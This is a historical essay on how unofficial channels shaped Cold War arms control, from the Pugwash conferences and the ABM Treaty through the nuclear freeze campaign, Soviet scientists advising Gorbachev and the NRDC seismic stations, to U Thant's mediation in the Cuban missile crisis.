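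The organisers had planned to meet in New Delhi in January 1957, but the Suez crisis made travel too uncertain. They then accepted an offer from Cyrus Eaton, a Canadian-American steel and railway magnate, to pay for everything if they met at his lodge in the fishing village of Pugwash, Nova Scotia. Twenty-two scientists came from ten countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union and China.

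### How the conferences worked

A Continuing Committee, at first three Britons, an American and a Russian, chose the topics and the participants. Officially, participants came as individuals and spoke for no government. They met in private for three to five days, argued about one another's papers, then published a statement of findings and recommendations. The committee sent the proceedings to heads of state as well as to participants. By 1962 the annual conference had grown to 175 people, which is too many for a frank conversation, and from 1964 the organisers added small study groups on particular subjects.

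The Pugwash conferences are an example of Track II diplomacy, whose advocates usually hope for one of two results. Participants may think of a solution that officials, who are bound by instructions, would not dare to propose. Or they may come to trust one another enough to believe what they hear about the other side's fears and intentions. Neither result matters much until somebody takes it to an official who can act on it. Rotblat described Pugwash in 1967 as an unofficial channel in which people could air ideas "before they were taken up officially".

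American scientists in Pugwash were well placed to reach policymakers. *Transnational Nuclear Arms Control during the Cold War* (Evangelista, 2023) describes an arms control seminar at Harvard and MIT around 1960 that brought together scientists active in Pugwash, such as Jerome Wiesner and Paul Doty, with Henry Kissinger and McGeorge Bundy. Wiesner became Kennedy's science adviser, and Bundy and Kissinger each served as national security adviser. Even so, American scientists had to compete with many other groups for a president's attention. Evangelista points out that Soviet leaders respected scientists and gave them privileged access. Private persuasion may therefore have suited the Soviet Union better than public protest, which Khrushchev could ignore.

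Researchers have trouble measuring what such meetings achieve. Governments tend to permit them when relations are already improving, so a treaty that follows a conference may have the same cause as the conference. Pugwash began during the thaw after Stalin's death, and official disarmament talks resumed in the same period.

### Cyrus Eaton's money

Eaton paid for the first two conferences and the fifth, and gave $10,000 of the $24,000 the organisers raised for Americans to travel to the third. His staff were nearly as useful as his money. At the second conference, in Lac Beauport, Canada, his assistant Betty Royon and the British radiobiologist Patricia Lindop processed almost 1,000 pages of papers and records, according to *Patronage Impossible* (Sachse, 2020). At the 1959 meeting in Baden, Austria, the organisers did without Eaton's office, and Rotblat thought the meeting was less effective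 as a result.

But Eaton was also politically outspoken and had a press office. He praised Khrushchev, criticised American foreign policy and compared the FBI to the Gestapo on national television. He ran other conferences at the same lodge, journalists confused these with the scientists' meetings, and Eaton did little to discourage the confusion. The three American committee members feared for their reputations. In September 1960 Eaton told reporters that the next session of "his" conference would be in Moscow because the State Department would not admit Chinese physicists. The three Americans replied in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that Eaton had never had any say in the content of the scientists' meetings and would not fund another.

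Eaton made it easier for American conservatives to dismiss the scientists as Soviet dupes, which must have reduced their influence in Washington somewhat, though there is no sign that he dictated their conclusions. The break with Eaton was also expensive. *History of Philanthropy Literature Review* (Karnofsky, 2019) reports that the leaders of the American Pugwash group thought they needed $50,000 in 1963 and in most years got by on about half that.

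### Delegates who could not speak freely

The Soviet state was a more serious problem than Eaton. Its officials hoped to use Pugwash to spread their own disarmament proposals. They decided which scientists could travel, watched them abroad and tried to control what they said, with mixed success. One Soviet participant worked for the KGB. In 1971 the political scientist Lawrence Scheinman doubted that Pugwash was consistently non-governmental, since communist countries sent official delegations. Kraft and colleagues add that historians should ask how closely Western participants worked with their own governments, because intelligence agencies on both sides took an interest in scientific exchanges.

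A Western scientist could not easily tell whether a Soviet colleague believed what he was saying. The Soviet delegates had to show enough independence for the Americans to take them seriously and enough loyalty for Moscow to let them come back. The two sides apparently needed years of meetings to trust each other.

Still, the Soviet delegates' dependence on the state also gave them their influence. A Soviet physicist who openly disagreed with the government would have spoken more honestly with foreign colleagues, but would have had nobody in the Kremlin to report to. Even the surveillance may have helped, since somebody in Moscow was reading accounts of what the Americans had argued.

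Shared training in physics did not guarantee agreement either. When official American and Soviet experts discussed seismic data in 1959, they interpreted it along national lines, according to an article in Physics Today. The Americans kept stressing the limits of any monitoring system, which fit their government's doubts about a complete test ban. Rotblat later wrote that the Pugwash sessions on the test-ban negotiations, held at Baden that summer, became "very heated".

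### Sealed boxes and a misunderstood number

At the London conference in September 1962, three American and three Soviet scientists proposed a way around the dispute over underground tests. Technicians would install "black boxes", sealed automatic seismic stations with no staff, in earthquake-prone parts of the Soviet Union. The seal addressed Western concerns that Soviet operators would tamper with the readings, and the lack of staff addressed Soviet concerns about foreign spies. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) explained in its March 1963 newsletter that an international body or the other side would have some control over the equipment and the data.

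Khrushchev took up the idea and in December 1962 added three such stations to his renewed offer of inspections. Washington would accept the boxes only in addition to its own detection network and inspections. Better recordings could reduce the number of suspicious events, but inspectors would still have to visit the site when the signal was ambiguous.

British Pugwash (2025) credits the London meeting and the discussions that followed it with influencing the Partial Test Ban Treaty. This is hard to accept for the boxes, which were meant for policing underground tests. The treaty permits those tests, so the negotiators in Moscow could leave the boxes out. The proposal did affect the talks, because it gave Khrushchev a way to offer some verification on Soviet soil without admitting many foreigners, but it did not produce a commitment.

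Informal negotiation also carried a risk of misunderstanding. That winter Khrushchev was mistaken about how many inspections Washington would accept, apparently because of two private conversations in the autumn of 1962. In one, Wiesner suggested to a Soviet scientist that Khrushchev could offer three or four, Kennedy could ask for seven or eight, and they might agree on about five. Moscow seems to have taken the suggested opening offer as the number Washington would finally accept. In the other, Arthur Dean, the American test-ban negotiator, discussed numbers with a Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov. The Soviet side understood him to have said two to four, but Dean insisted that he had said eight to ten.

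Dean was an official negotiator and Wiesner worked in the White House, so this was more than private scientists meddling in diplomacy. But the conversations had the attractions of Track II diplomacy, since nobody was speaking under instructions and there was no agreed record. The listener had to guess whether a figure was a personal idea or a hint from the president, and everyone who passed it on had some reason to make it sound hopeful.

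Even careful observers disagreed about the American position. FAS put the January 1963 proposal at eight to ten inspections, while *Towards a Test Ban*, published in The Harvard Crimson that March, put it at ten to twelve. The informal channel had made agreement look closer than it was, then left Khrushchev angrier than he would have been without any hints.

### Why a missile defence can speed up an arms race

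An anti-ballistic missile, or ABM, is meant to shoot down incoming nuclear missiles. In the early 1960s the Soviet Union was building a system to protect Moscow, and the US Army wanted one of its own. American scientists who had studied the problem came to think such systems were dangerous, although defence seemed obviously good to most people.

Suppose that countries A and B have 1,000 warheads each, and that a surprise attack by either would destroy 80% of the other's. After an attack by B, country A would have 200 warheads to retaliate with, which is enough to deter B from attacking. Now B builds a defence that can shoot down 150 warheads, so only 50 of A's 200 would get through. To land 200 again, A needs 350 to survive, and if an attack would still destroy 80% of its warheads, it must start with 1,750. B's defence has given A a reason to build 750 more warheads. B cannot be sure what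 those are for, and will probably build more warheads as well.

A crisis also becomes more dangerous. If A attacked first with everything it had, 850 warheads would land on B, but if B attacked first, only 50 would hit B in retaliation. A frightened leader of B might decide that 50 was bearable. A's leader, knowing this, would also have a reason to attack first.

The argument holds even if the defence does not work, because A's planners cannot test B's interceptors and must allow for the possibility that the system is as good as B hopes. Many of the American scientists thought that a determined attacker could defeat any such system, so the two countries might pay for a bigger arms race and get no protection.

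### How Soviet views changed

American experts had already worked out this reasoning at home, as Adler's study of arms control describes. The Pugwash meetings offered a chance to put it to Soviet scientists. In *Arms Control Physics*, von Hippel dates this effort to 1964 and thinks it contributed to the eventual treaty.

The best-documented change of mind is that of Mikhail Millionshchikov, the physicist who led the Soviet Pugwash group. In January 1964 he was deeply sceptical of the idea that each side should protect the other's ability to retaliate. It would have seemed strange to him because the Soviet military still planned to strike first if an American attack seemed imminent. By the end of the year, after several informal meetings with Americans, he had become more sympathetic. Two American scientists who saw him before and after the change attributed it to those conversations. Much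 of the persuading took place outside the big annual conferences, on private visits and in the Soviet-American Disarmament Study Group, a smaller body that grew out of Pugwash.

Soviet leaders changed their position later. In June 1967 President Johnson met the Soviet prime minister, Alexei Kosygin, at Glassboro, New Jersey, and the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, explained the case against missile defence. Kosygin rejected it angrily. At that year's Pugwash conference, a leading Soviet scientist supported limits while a Soviet military official opposed them, and the political leadership heard about the disagreement. In December Soviet government officials attended a meeting of the study group.

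Six months later the foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, announced that the Soviet Union was ready to discuss limits on defences as well as on offensive missiles. The Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia delayed the talks until November 1969. In the talks, the Soviet negotiators were keener to limit defences than offensive weapons. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed the United States and the Soviet Union two defensive sites each, one around the capital and one around a missile field, with no more than 100 interceptors at each site. Two years later the two countries agreed to reduce the limit to one site each.

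The dates fit the claim that scientists made a difference. The Soviet position changed in the year after Kosygin rejected the argument against missile defences from an American defence secretary, and Soviet scientists could make the same argument without seeming to want an advantage for Washington. But the United States had also announced in September 1967 that it would build its own missile defence, which gave Moscow something to gain from a deal regardless of what its scientists thought.

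### The people who remember it

Most of the testimony about Pugwash comes from people who took part. Rubinson's *Pugwash literature review* (2019) lists the obstacles for historians: private meetings, a complicated organisation and no central archive. He also found that historians have paid less attention to money and to communism and anticommunism, the subjects on which the conferences were most open to criticism. According to Karnofsky's summary, the review still gives Pugwash considerable credit. Historians associate the conferences particularly with the test ban and the ABM Treaty, and in both cases people closely involved in the negotiations said Pugwash had helped. Karnofsky, whose organisation helped pay for the review, found the case for influence fairly strong but noted that a literature review does not examine any one episode in great detail.

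Testimony from negotiators is better evidence of Pugwash's influence than claims by its organisers. In its July 1964 newsletter, Pugwash (1964) wrote that there was "little doubt" that its discussions had inspired a 1962 Soviet proposal to let each superpower keep a minimum deterrent during disarmament. It also pointed to a close match between what participants had discussed and what governments were negotiating. But the match could equally mean that the Soviet scientists had brought their government's ideas to the conferences.

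In 1972 Millionshchikov drafted a report for the Soviet Academy of Sciences that traced six agreements to Pugwash proposals: the test ban, the ABM Treaty, the Non-Proliferation Treaty, the Seabed Treaty, the Biological Weapons Convention and the first agreement on offensive missiles. The Academy sponsored Soviet participation, so he had good reason to give Pugwash too much credit. The report still shows that a well-placed insider saw informing the government as the purpose of the meetings.

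Rotblat both ran Pugwash and wrote its early histories. Sachse notes that Rotblat's account of the 1958 conference mentions Eaton as a guest and donor but omits Eaton's speech at the closing ceremony in Vienna. In the 1994 interview, Rotblat described Millionshchikov as a very powerful figure and said he had died in 1982, but Millionshchikov died in 1973. The error is small and may be the transcriber's, but historians rely on memories like these to establish who persuaded whom in 1964.

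More recent writers tend to be cautious. Kubbig (1998), working from records that nobody had studied systematically, called the scientists icebreakers and valued the conferences as a forum, but found limits to what they could do. Christiansen and Simonen (2025), in a book about Pugwash, call its impact on world politics "modest".

### Would Moscow have signed anyway?

Matthew Evangelista's *Unarmed Forces* (1999), which Kraft and colleagues call the seminal work on Pugwash, makes the fullest case that the scientists changed Soviet policy on missile defence. Its argument depends on several steps, and the later ones are weaker.

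The meetings probably changed what the leading Soviet participants thought, though they might have changed their minds anyway. They could read American journals, and a few Soviet citizens who never attended Pugwash came to oppose missile defence on their own, but those people seem to have been unusually independent. The published American articles were about American interests, whereas at a private meeting an American could explain why limits would be good for the Soviet Union and answer objections for as long as it took. In 1957 there had been almost nowhere else to have such a conversation.

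It is harder to show that the Soviet scientists passed this on. They could have, since they or their superiors at the Academy knew Brezhnev, Kosygin and members of the commission that handled arms control. But there is very little direct evidence of what they told these officials, as one would expect given Soviet secrecy. Soviet officials did begin to use the American argument about stability, so they had learned it. They may not have believed it, because negotiators often borrow the other side's language to reach a deal.

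It is also unclear whether the leaders needed persuading. Brezhnev and Kosygin wanted an arms control agreement with Washington for its own sake. If their technical advisers had concluded that missile defence was hopeless, the leaders had little to lose by giving it up and didn't need a theory of stability to persuade them. If they still had hopes for the technology, as Evangelista believes, a wish for better relations would hardly have been enough, and the scientists' warning could have been decisive. The available evidence supports the two accounts about equally well.

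A fair assessment is that Pugwash made the ABM Treaty, which was already likely, more likely. Admirers of Track II diplomacy sometimes call the treaty a big win for the method, but that is too strong if there was a fifty-fifty chance that Moscow would have accepted the same limits without the scientists. Making the treaty more likely would still be a remarkable achievement for an organisation whose American branch often had about $25,000 a year to spend.

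Pugwash passed on an existing idea rather than producing a new one. The scientists came to trust one another, but there is no sign that this trust spread to officials or that governments used the conferences to exchange secrets about their missile defences. Pugwash's influence seems to have come from frequent contact, access to the leadership and good timing. Most Track II meetings have less of all three, so the ABM Treaty shows what such talks may achieve at their best but is weak evidence of what they usually achieve.

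The treaty did less than its supporters had hoped. In 1972 neither side had plans for a defence that could stop a full-scale attack, so the treaty had little to prevent in the short run, and the Soviet stockpile of warheads kept growing quickly. It did give the two governments a common language for later negotiations, and relations improved for some years. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2002.

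## Did scientists and protesters move Reagan and Gorbachev in the 1980s?

When Ronald Reagan became president in January 1981, his administration planned to expand the American nuclear arsenal before negotiating about it. In December 1987, Reagan and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, signed the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated both countries' land-based missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In between, huge crowds in America and Western Europe protested against nuclear weapons, and a few Soviet physicists who knew American arms control experts became advisers to Gorbachev. The protesters affected what Reagan said and how soon he negotiated. The physicists affected Soviet actions more directly, but only while Gorbachev was in control.

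### The freeze campaign

In December 1979 Randall Forsberg, an American defence researcher, urged a meeting of peace groups to change their demand that the United States stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Forsberg thought most Americans would support a halt if it applied to both countries. Her four-page proposal of April 1980 called on both to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. Since the two arsenals were roughly equal, neither side would be giving up a lead.

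In November 1980, 59 of the 62 towns in western Massachusetts that voted on a freeze approved it, according to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*. Many of the same voters chose Reagan. Maar's *A Force to be Reckoned With* reports that he carried 33 communities there and that the freeze won in 30 of them. On 12 June 1982, nearly a million people gathered in New York for the largest political rally the country had seen. Later that year, about a third of the American electorate could vote on the freeze, in ten states, the District of Columbia and 37 cities and counties. It won in nine of the states and all but three of the localities.

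Polls in 1983 found, on average, 72% in favour of a nuclear freeze and 20% against. Support may have been shallower than it appeared. In a Newsweek poll in March 1982, 60% favoured a freeze but 43% had not heard of the campaign for one, so some people were apparently agreeing with an idea they had just heard from the pollster.

The House of Representatives passed a freeze resolution in the spring of 1983, but the Republican-controlled Senate rejected a similar one. Maar argues that politicians used the campaign's popularity to win elections and then weakened the resolution. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform, and Reagan beat them easily. The United States and the Soviet Union never negotiated a freeze, and by the late 1980s the movement had faded from public view.

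### What changed in Washington

The White House privately took the freeze campaign seriously. David Gergen, its communications director, recalled that many officials saw the freeze as "a dagger pointed at the heart of the administration's defense program". Robert McFarlane, who later became national security adviser, led a group of officials from the CIA, the Pentagon and other agencies to oppose the freeze. He told them and their deputies to each make at least four public appearances within thirty days, according to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*.

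On 16 April 1982 a White House aide, Red Cavaney, advised in a memo against deriding supporters of the nuclear freeze, because their beliefs might be "strongly rooted in the morals of the argument". The next day Reagan said on the radio that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought", and told protesters, "I'm with you." The memo probably came too late to affect the broadcast, and Reagan had already told reporters in March that nobody would win a nuclear war. But the memo and the broadcast took the same approach of agreeing with the protesters about the danger while disagreeing about the remedy.

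Such words committed Reagan to little, and he kept attacking the campaign. In November 1982 he claimed that "foreign agents" had helped start it, although FBI and CIA officials told Congress they had no evidence that Moscow directed it.

There is better evidence that the campaign affected the talks. Knopf (2018), in *Activism and the Prevention of Nuclear War*, concludes that the administration had wanted to delay arms talks until it had modernised its weapons, and that the freeze campaign made it start talks with the Soviets earlier. Congress added to the pressure by funding only 50 of the 200 new long-range MX missiles the administration wanted, and senators expected a commitment to disarmament in return for even those. To get the money, McFarlane said, "you had to have an arms control policy worthy of the name". Congress had other reasons to doubt the MX, including its cost, so the protesters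 deserve only part of the credit for this pressure.

Knopf also found that protest movements had little influence on the details once serious negotiations began. The INF Treaty is a partial exception, because Reagan could hardly withdraw an offer he had made largely to calm the public. In November 1981 he proposed the "zero option", under which the Soviet Union would scrap its medium-range missiles and the United States would not deploy new ones in Western Europe. Officials later disagreed about whether they had designed the offer for Moscow to refuse, but they agreed that it was connected to the European protests. Moscow refused, and the American missiles began to arrive in late 1983. When Gorbachev showed in 1987 that he would accept such a deal, Reagan's secretary of state, George Shultz, thought backing out would be "political dynamite".

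### Strength, conviction and pressure

George H. W. Bush, Reagan's vice-president and successor, explained the treaties differently in 1992: "We didn't listen to the nuclear freeze crowd." In this view, the American build-up convinced Moscow that it had to make a deal. Wittner replies that Gorbachev and his senior colleagues denied that American military power had intimidated them. Their denial is weak evidence, since few leaders admit to giving in. The build-up helps explain the INF Treaty, because Washington would have had no new missiles to trade for the Soviet ones if the European protesters had stopped them in 1983. But it does not explain why the administration opened talks in 1981 and 1982, before it had most of the new weapons.

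Other historians, including Paul Lettow and Martin and Annelise Anderson, credit Reagan's own beliefs. They portray a president who hated nuclear weapons and wanted to abolish them. Maar objects that these accounts neglect domestic politics. Reagan's conviction seems to have been real, since he kept talking about abolition even when it horrified his own officials. In *Dreams for a Decade*, Freeman counts both Reagan and Gorbachev among the decade's nuclear abolitionists and argues that they and the popular movements together shifted the goal of arms control from limiting weapons to reducing them.

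In the autumn of 1983, Reagan told Shultz that if things got "hotter and hotter" and arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should go and see the Soviet leader, Yuri Andropov, and propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. The remark suggests how his beliefs combined with public pressure. Without the protesters, Reagan would probably still have wanted an agreement with Gorbachev in his second term, but he would have had less reason to negotiate in his first, or to take public positions that his officials could not easily abandon.

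Reagan also competed with the freeze campaign. In March 1983 he announced the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), a plan for missile defences in space that he said would make nuclear missiles obsolete. Maar thinks this took away much of the campaign's momentum. SDI also gave Soviet physicists a reason to talk to American ones.

### How physicists reached Gorbachev

Evgeny Velikhov, a fusion physicist and vice-president of the Soviet Academy of Sciences, had developed powerful lasers, so Soviet leaders asked him to help review proposals for their own space-based missile defence. The reviewers stressed the weaknesses of such a system. Velikhov and Roald Sagdeev, who directed the Academy's Space Research Institute, had also discussed arms control with senior American physicists, much as an earlier generation had done through Pugwash. After Reagan announced SDI, Velikhov set up a committee of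 Soviet scientists to work with American colleagues. Sagdeev led studies advising the government not to copy SDI, because much cheaper countermeasures could defeat it.

In December 1984 the Communist Party's Central Committee invited Velikhov to accompany Gorbachev, then a younger member of the leadership, on a trip to Britain. Gorbachev took power three months later and Velikhov became a close adviser, according to *How Soviet and US scientists helped end the Cold War nuclear arms race* (2026), by von Hippel, Sagdeev and Cochran, three physicists who took part in these events. The Americans had not planned this. In *Adventures in Nuclear Arms Control* (Kurokawa and von Hippel, 2021), von Hippel says of the Soviet scientists, "We hoped they were influential but we didn't know."

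It is harder to say how much the scientists changed Gorbachev's mind. Von Hippel's *Arms-control advisers* (2013) describes Velikhov as part of a circle in which both Gorbachev and his liberal advisers wanted to end the arms race, and leaders tend to choose advisers they already agree with. Gorbachev himself said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the conclusions and demands of scientists, physicians and antiwar groups. According to Rubinson's literature review, he also told Joseph Rotblat that Pugwash scientists had been crucial in shaping his views against nuclear weapons. But he made the first remark to an American newspaper and the second to a founder of Pugwash, so he may have been partly flattering his listeners.

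Gorbachev's remarks in a closed meeting are better evidence. At the Reykjavik summit in October 1986, he refused to cut missiles unless Reagan accepted limits on SDI. In February 1987 he told the Politburo, the Party's top committee, to separate medium-range missiles from that dispute as "our response to the state of public opinion around the world". The physicist Andrei Sakharov, whom Gorbachev had recently released from internal exile, had urged the same step at a Moscow conference that month. This real concession opened the way to the INF Treaty. It came almost two years after Gorbachev took power, although Soviet scientists had been telling the government since 1984 that SDI was easy to counter.

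Research on nuclear winter gave both leaders another argument against nuclear war. In 1983 American researchers calculated that smoke from burning cities could block enough sunlight to cool the land and ruin harvests, and Soviet scientists got similar results. Reagan mentioned the idea in an interview in February 1985, and Gorbachev said many years later that it had spurred him to act. But Reagan had been saying since 1982 that nobody could win a nuclear war, so the studies supported a view he already held.

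The physicians' movement is easier to connect to a particular decision. Its leaders were two cardiologists, Bernard Lown of the United States and Evgeny Chazov, who treated the Soviet leadership. In June 1984 Lown proposed that one side halt nuclear tests as a first step the other could copy, and Gorbachev tried this the following year.

### One request to two governments

The Center for Defense Information, a private group in Washington, asked both superpowers for a nuclear test ban. It wrote to Reagan in 1984 and was turned down on 31 December by a State Department official, who called a ban a long-term objective, doubted that anyone could verify it, and said the United States needed to test to keep its deterrent credible. On 18 January 1985 the group wrote to Konstantin Chernenko, Gorbachev's predecessor, who died in March without replying. In April the Soviet ambassador delivered a favourable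 reply in person. The Soviet news agency Tass said Moscow had agreed to a moratorium at the group's urging, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviets Ready for Moratorium on Atomic Tests*.

Tass had good reason to flatter an American lobby, and the private reply was more hedged, since it seemed to make the halt depend on other nuclear powers. But the Soviet Union stopped testing on 6 August 1985 even though the United States did not. The halt was planned to last until the end of the year, and Gorbachev then extended it. The Chernobyl accident in April 1986 probably influenced him, according to Evangelista's *The paradox of state strength* (1995).

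In July 1986 about 120 scientists met in Moscow to consider what the Soviet Union should do if the Americans kept refusing to stop testing, according to *A 'New Way of Thinking' in the Soviet Union* (Fawcett, Forer and colleagues, 1986). Gorbachev told them that his decision depended largely on whether Washington was ready to disarm. The Los Angeles Times' *Gorbachev Opens Drive on Arms Control* reported that Washington still cited verification and its plans to update its weapons as reasons not to stop. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 26 February 1987, after a moratorium of almost nineteen months during which the Reagan administration had continued to test.

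### Seismometers in Kazakhstan

An American environmental group, the Natural Resources Defense Council (NRDC), tried to answer the objection about verification. In May 1986 NRDC physicist Thomas Cochran proposed that the group and the Soviet Academy run seismic stations near each country's main test site. Within six days Velikhov had government approval for the basic idea, and the two organisations signed an agreement.

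The CPSU Central Committee gave its formal approval in *CPSU CC Resolution* (1986) on 9 July, the day the scientists set up their first station in Kazakhstan. The resolution also ordered an interview with Velikhov in *Pravda* and a television report from a station. An American seismologist had already told the Los Angeles Times, in *Seismology Experts*, that he suspected the Soviets' motives were not just scientific, but he thought the experiments were still worth doing.

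The NRDC raised about $1 million in three weeks from foundations, individual donors and the public, according to Cochran's *The NRDC/Soviet Academy of Sciences Joint Nuclear Test Ban Verification Project* (1987). The Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California lent most of the first instruments and later bought more than $600,000 worth of better equipment. The Soviets provided buildings, power lines and boreholes 70 to 100 metres deep, which shielded the instruments from surface noise. By the end of August three stations were working about 200 kilometres from the Semipalatinsk test site.

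In 1958 experts had struggled to tell small underground explosions from earthquakes at a distance. Stations inside the country could record rapid vibrations, which help tell the two apart but fade as they travel. Charles Archambeau, the project's chief seismologist, and two colleagues had calculated that 40 such stations, 25 of them in the Soviet Union, could detect violations of a ban on explosions above one kiloton, even if a cheater muffled the blast in a large cavern. They assumed that the Soviet Union had quiet sites and that rapid vibrations travelled well through its rock, and the early Kazakh data fitted both assumptions.

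The stations could also help settle an accusation of cheating. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, and the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken it, based on the strength of seismic waves from Soviet tests. But the rock deep under the Kazakh site weakens these waves less than the rock under Nevada does, so a Soviet test looks larger on distant instruments than an American test of the same size. Seismologists could use the Kazakhstan stations' recordings of American tests to help correct for the difference. In April 1987 Cochran reported that the preliminary analysis was consistent with Soviet compliance.

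The stations never recorded a Soviet nuclear test, because none took place until February 1987 and from then on a Soviet officer sealed the instruments before each one. Delays in restarting them left the stations idle about half the time that spring. Cochran argued that this mattered little, because the purpose was to develop ways of catching secret tests and the NRDC now received advance notice of Soviet tests. The project did show that Moscow would admit foreign scientists and instruments to a sensitive region, though a government determined to cheat would have been a much harder case.

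Washington gave the NRDC its export licence in little more than a week. But the Reagan administration would not let Soviet seismologists visit the Nevada stations unless they first attended an American nuclear test and watched a demonstration of a measuring method it wanted Moscow to accept. The Soviets refused, so their seismologists had seven days in the United States and chose the Nevada sites while in California, using slides, rock samples and maps. If the administration had been worried only about verification, it would have had little reason to obstruct them.

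The House of Representatives was more receptive, voting in August 1986 to stop American tests above one kiloton if the Soviet Union did the same. Von Hippel and colleagues say Soviet openness had "a dramatic impact" there, though as participants they may overrate it. Supporters needed six more years to win over the Senate. In October 1992 Bush signed a law that halted American testing and required the government to negotiate a complete ban.

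### Closed states and open states

Evangelista's argument helps explain the difference in speed. In the Soviet Union, outsiders had few ways of reaching the leadership. The Party still decided which scientists could meet foreigners, and parliament had no opposition for a campaign to win over. But a handful of people made the decisions, so if they accepted an idea, the government carried it out. American campaigners could approach Congress, the press, the agencies and the White House, but any of several institutions could block them, so they might persuade most of the public and still not get their policy.

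The test moratorium fits this well. The Soviet Union stopped testing less than seven months after the Center for Defense Information wrote to Chernenko, while the United States stopped almost eight years after the group's letter to Reagan was rejected. The seismic project also fits. Evangelista notes that senior American officials disliked it but had little effect on how middle- and low-level officials handled it, so the sensitive exports went smoothly but the routine visas did not.

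The nuclear freeze campaign fits this pattern less well. Reagan changed his language within weeks after the freeze resolution appeared in Congress, and legislators cut the MX programme by three-quarters. An open state can evidently make partial changes quickly, even when nobody can get the whole government to agree.

The Soviet response also depended on who was in charge. Chernenko led the same closed state as Gorbachev and left the Center's letter unanswered, although he was dying and had only seven weeks to reply. Access to the leadership could not achieve much until the leader wanted the advice.

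The end of the Soviet moratorium showed that a decision a few people can make quickly is also easy to reverse. The American halt to testing took longer to win but has lasted through several changes of president. According to von Hippel and colleagues, every nuclear-armed state except North Korea has complied with the 1996 test ban treaty since 1998, even though the treaty is still not in force.

### After the Party lost its monopoly

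Around 1989 the Communist Party lost its monopoly on Soviet politics. Evangelista told the peace researcher Metta Spencer that Gorbachev then faced other pressures and civilian advisers had less influence (her notes appear in *Matthew Evangelista, 1994*). Scientists could speak more freely, but so could their opponents. Military officers in the new parliament argued for more tests, and American supporters of missile defence could more easily find Russian allies.

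Protesters gained from the same opening. A mass movement in Kazakhstan demanded an end to testing at Semipalatinsk, and by the spring of 1990 Moscow had agreed to close the site. That October the Soviet military tested in the Arctic instead. Evangelista found that the Kazakh movement had no effect on American test plans. But American scientists gained influence in Washington as their Russian colleagues lost it in Moscow. In his account, the Americans played a large part in President Clinton's decision to break with the Reagan and Bush policy on testing.

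Some of the joint work never became policy. In July 1989 Velikhov borrowed a Soviet cruiser for a day, and a neutron detector on a helicopter 70 metres away picked up signs of a nuclear warhead on board. American and Soviet scientists also worked out ways to verify that warheads had been dismantled and to estimate how much plutonium a reactor had produced. Researchers later confirmed that the reactor method was accurate, but no arms control agreement has used it. The INF Treaty lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew.

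One of the most successful proposals came as the Soviet Union was collapsing. At a workshop in Washington in October 1991, Thomas Neff, an MIT physicist, suggested to Viktor Mikhailov, the Soviet deputy minister of atomic energy, that his country dilute uranium from surplus warheads and sell it as reactor fuel. Between 1993 and 2013 Russia disposed of 500 tons of weapons-grade uranium this way, from about 20,000 warheads, and earned roughly $17 billion. Neff was offering a bankrupt nuclear industry a way to earn money, which may explain why his proposal was carried out even though, by Evangelista's argument, an outsider should have had more trouble getting a policy carried out in the Russia of the 1990s than under Gorbachev in 1985.

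## What has a UN Secretary-General or agency head achieved against a superpower's wishes?

Unlike Norman Cousins or the Pugwash physicists, the UN Secretary-General and the heads of international agencies lead organisations that usually include both sides of a dispute, so hostile governments normally hear them out. But the governments that appoint and fund them can get rid of them. Since 1962 these officials have mediated between the superpowers, published expert advice against a class of weapons and contradicted the American case for a war. They influenced a superpower's conduct mainly when its leader was already looking for a way to change course.

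### U Thant in the Cuban missile crisis

On 22 October 1962 President Kennedy announced that the Soviet Union was building nuclear missile sites in Cuba and that the US Navy would stop ships carrying weapons there. He called this a quarantine because a blockade is legally an act of war. U Thant, a Burmese diplomat, had been acting Secretary-General for less than a year. *Unsung Mediator* (Dorn and Pauk, 2009) reports that almost half the UN's members, most of them non-aligned, urged him to step in.

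On the afternoon of 24 October, a few hours after the quarantine began, Thant on his own initiative asked Khrushchev to suspend arms shipments and Kennedy to suspend the quarantine for two to three weeks while they talked. The Soviet ambassador scolded Thant for not condemning the blockade. Adlai Stevenson, by then the American ambassador to the UN, had tried to make him wait a day because the message did not mention the missile sites, where work could go on during the pause. Because that work could continue, Khrushchev gave up little when he accepted the next day. Kennedy replied politely that the solution was to remove the missiles, and he kept the quarantine in place.

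Thant's second appeal succeeded, but Washington had drafted it. Late on 24 October a Soviet tanker, the Bucharest, was approaching the American line, and Khrushchev had just told Kennedy that Soviet captains would not obey the US Navy. Kennedy wanted to give the Soviets "enough of an out" to stop their ships without humiliation, and suggested that Thant ask them to do it. Stevenson got Thant out of bed with a telephone call. He later told the under secretary of state, George Ball, that he had not mentioned to Thant that Washington already had a text (US State Department, *Memorandum of telephone conversation between Stevenson and Ball, October 25*). In the morning he handed Thant a typed page. That afternoon Thant sent its contents to Khrushchev almost word for word as his own proposal, and asked Kennedy to avoid a confrontation. Both leaders agreed.

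Stevenson later told the Senate that Thant's intervention had turned the Soviet ships away from Cuba, but the most dangerous ones had already been ordered back. *One Minute to Midnight* (Dobbs, 2008) shows from Soviet and American records that 16 missile-carrying ships received orders to turn back on the morning of 23 October, more than a day before Thant's first message. Khrushchev had let tankers and ships with civilian cargo sail on, and Thant's second appeal concerned those. A fight over a tanker could still have started a war, but Khrushchev had begun to retreat without the UN's help.

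There is better evidence that Thant's efforts restrained the Americans. When Ball explained the plan to McGeorge Bundy, the national security adviser, Bundy said the navy intended to challenge the tanker Bucharest at two in the morning, according to the US State Department's *Memorandum of telephone conversation between McGeorge Bundy and Ball, October 24*. Both men thought the ship should be left alone that night, since they could hardly ask Thant for a peace message and then stop a ship. The next evening Kennedy told the British prime minister that he did not want to sink a ship "when U Thant is supposedly arranging for the Russians to stay out". On 26 October the secretary of state, Dean Rusk, used Thant's talks as a reason to postpone night flights over Cuba with flares and a ban on fuel shipments. All these remarks were private, but Kennedy was looking for reasons to wait and might have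 found others.

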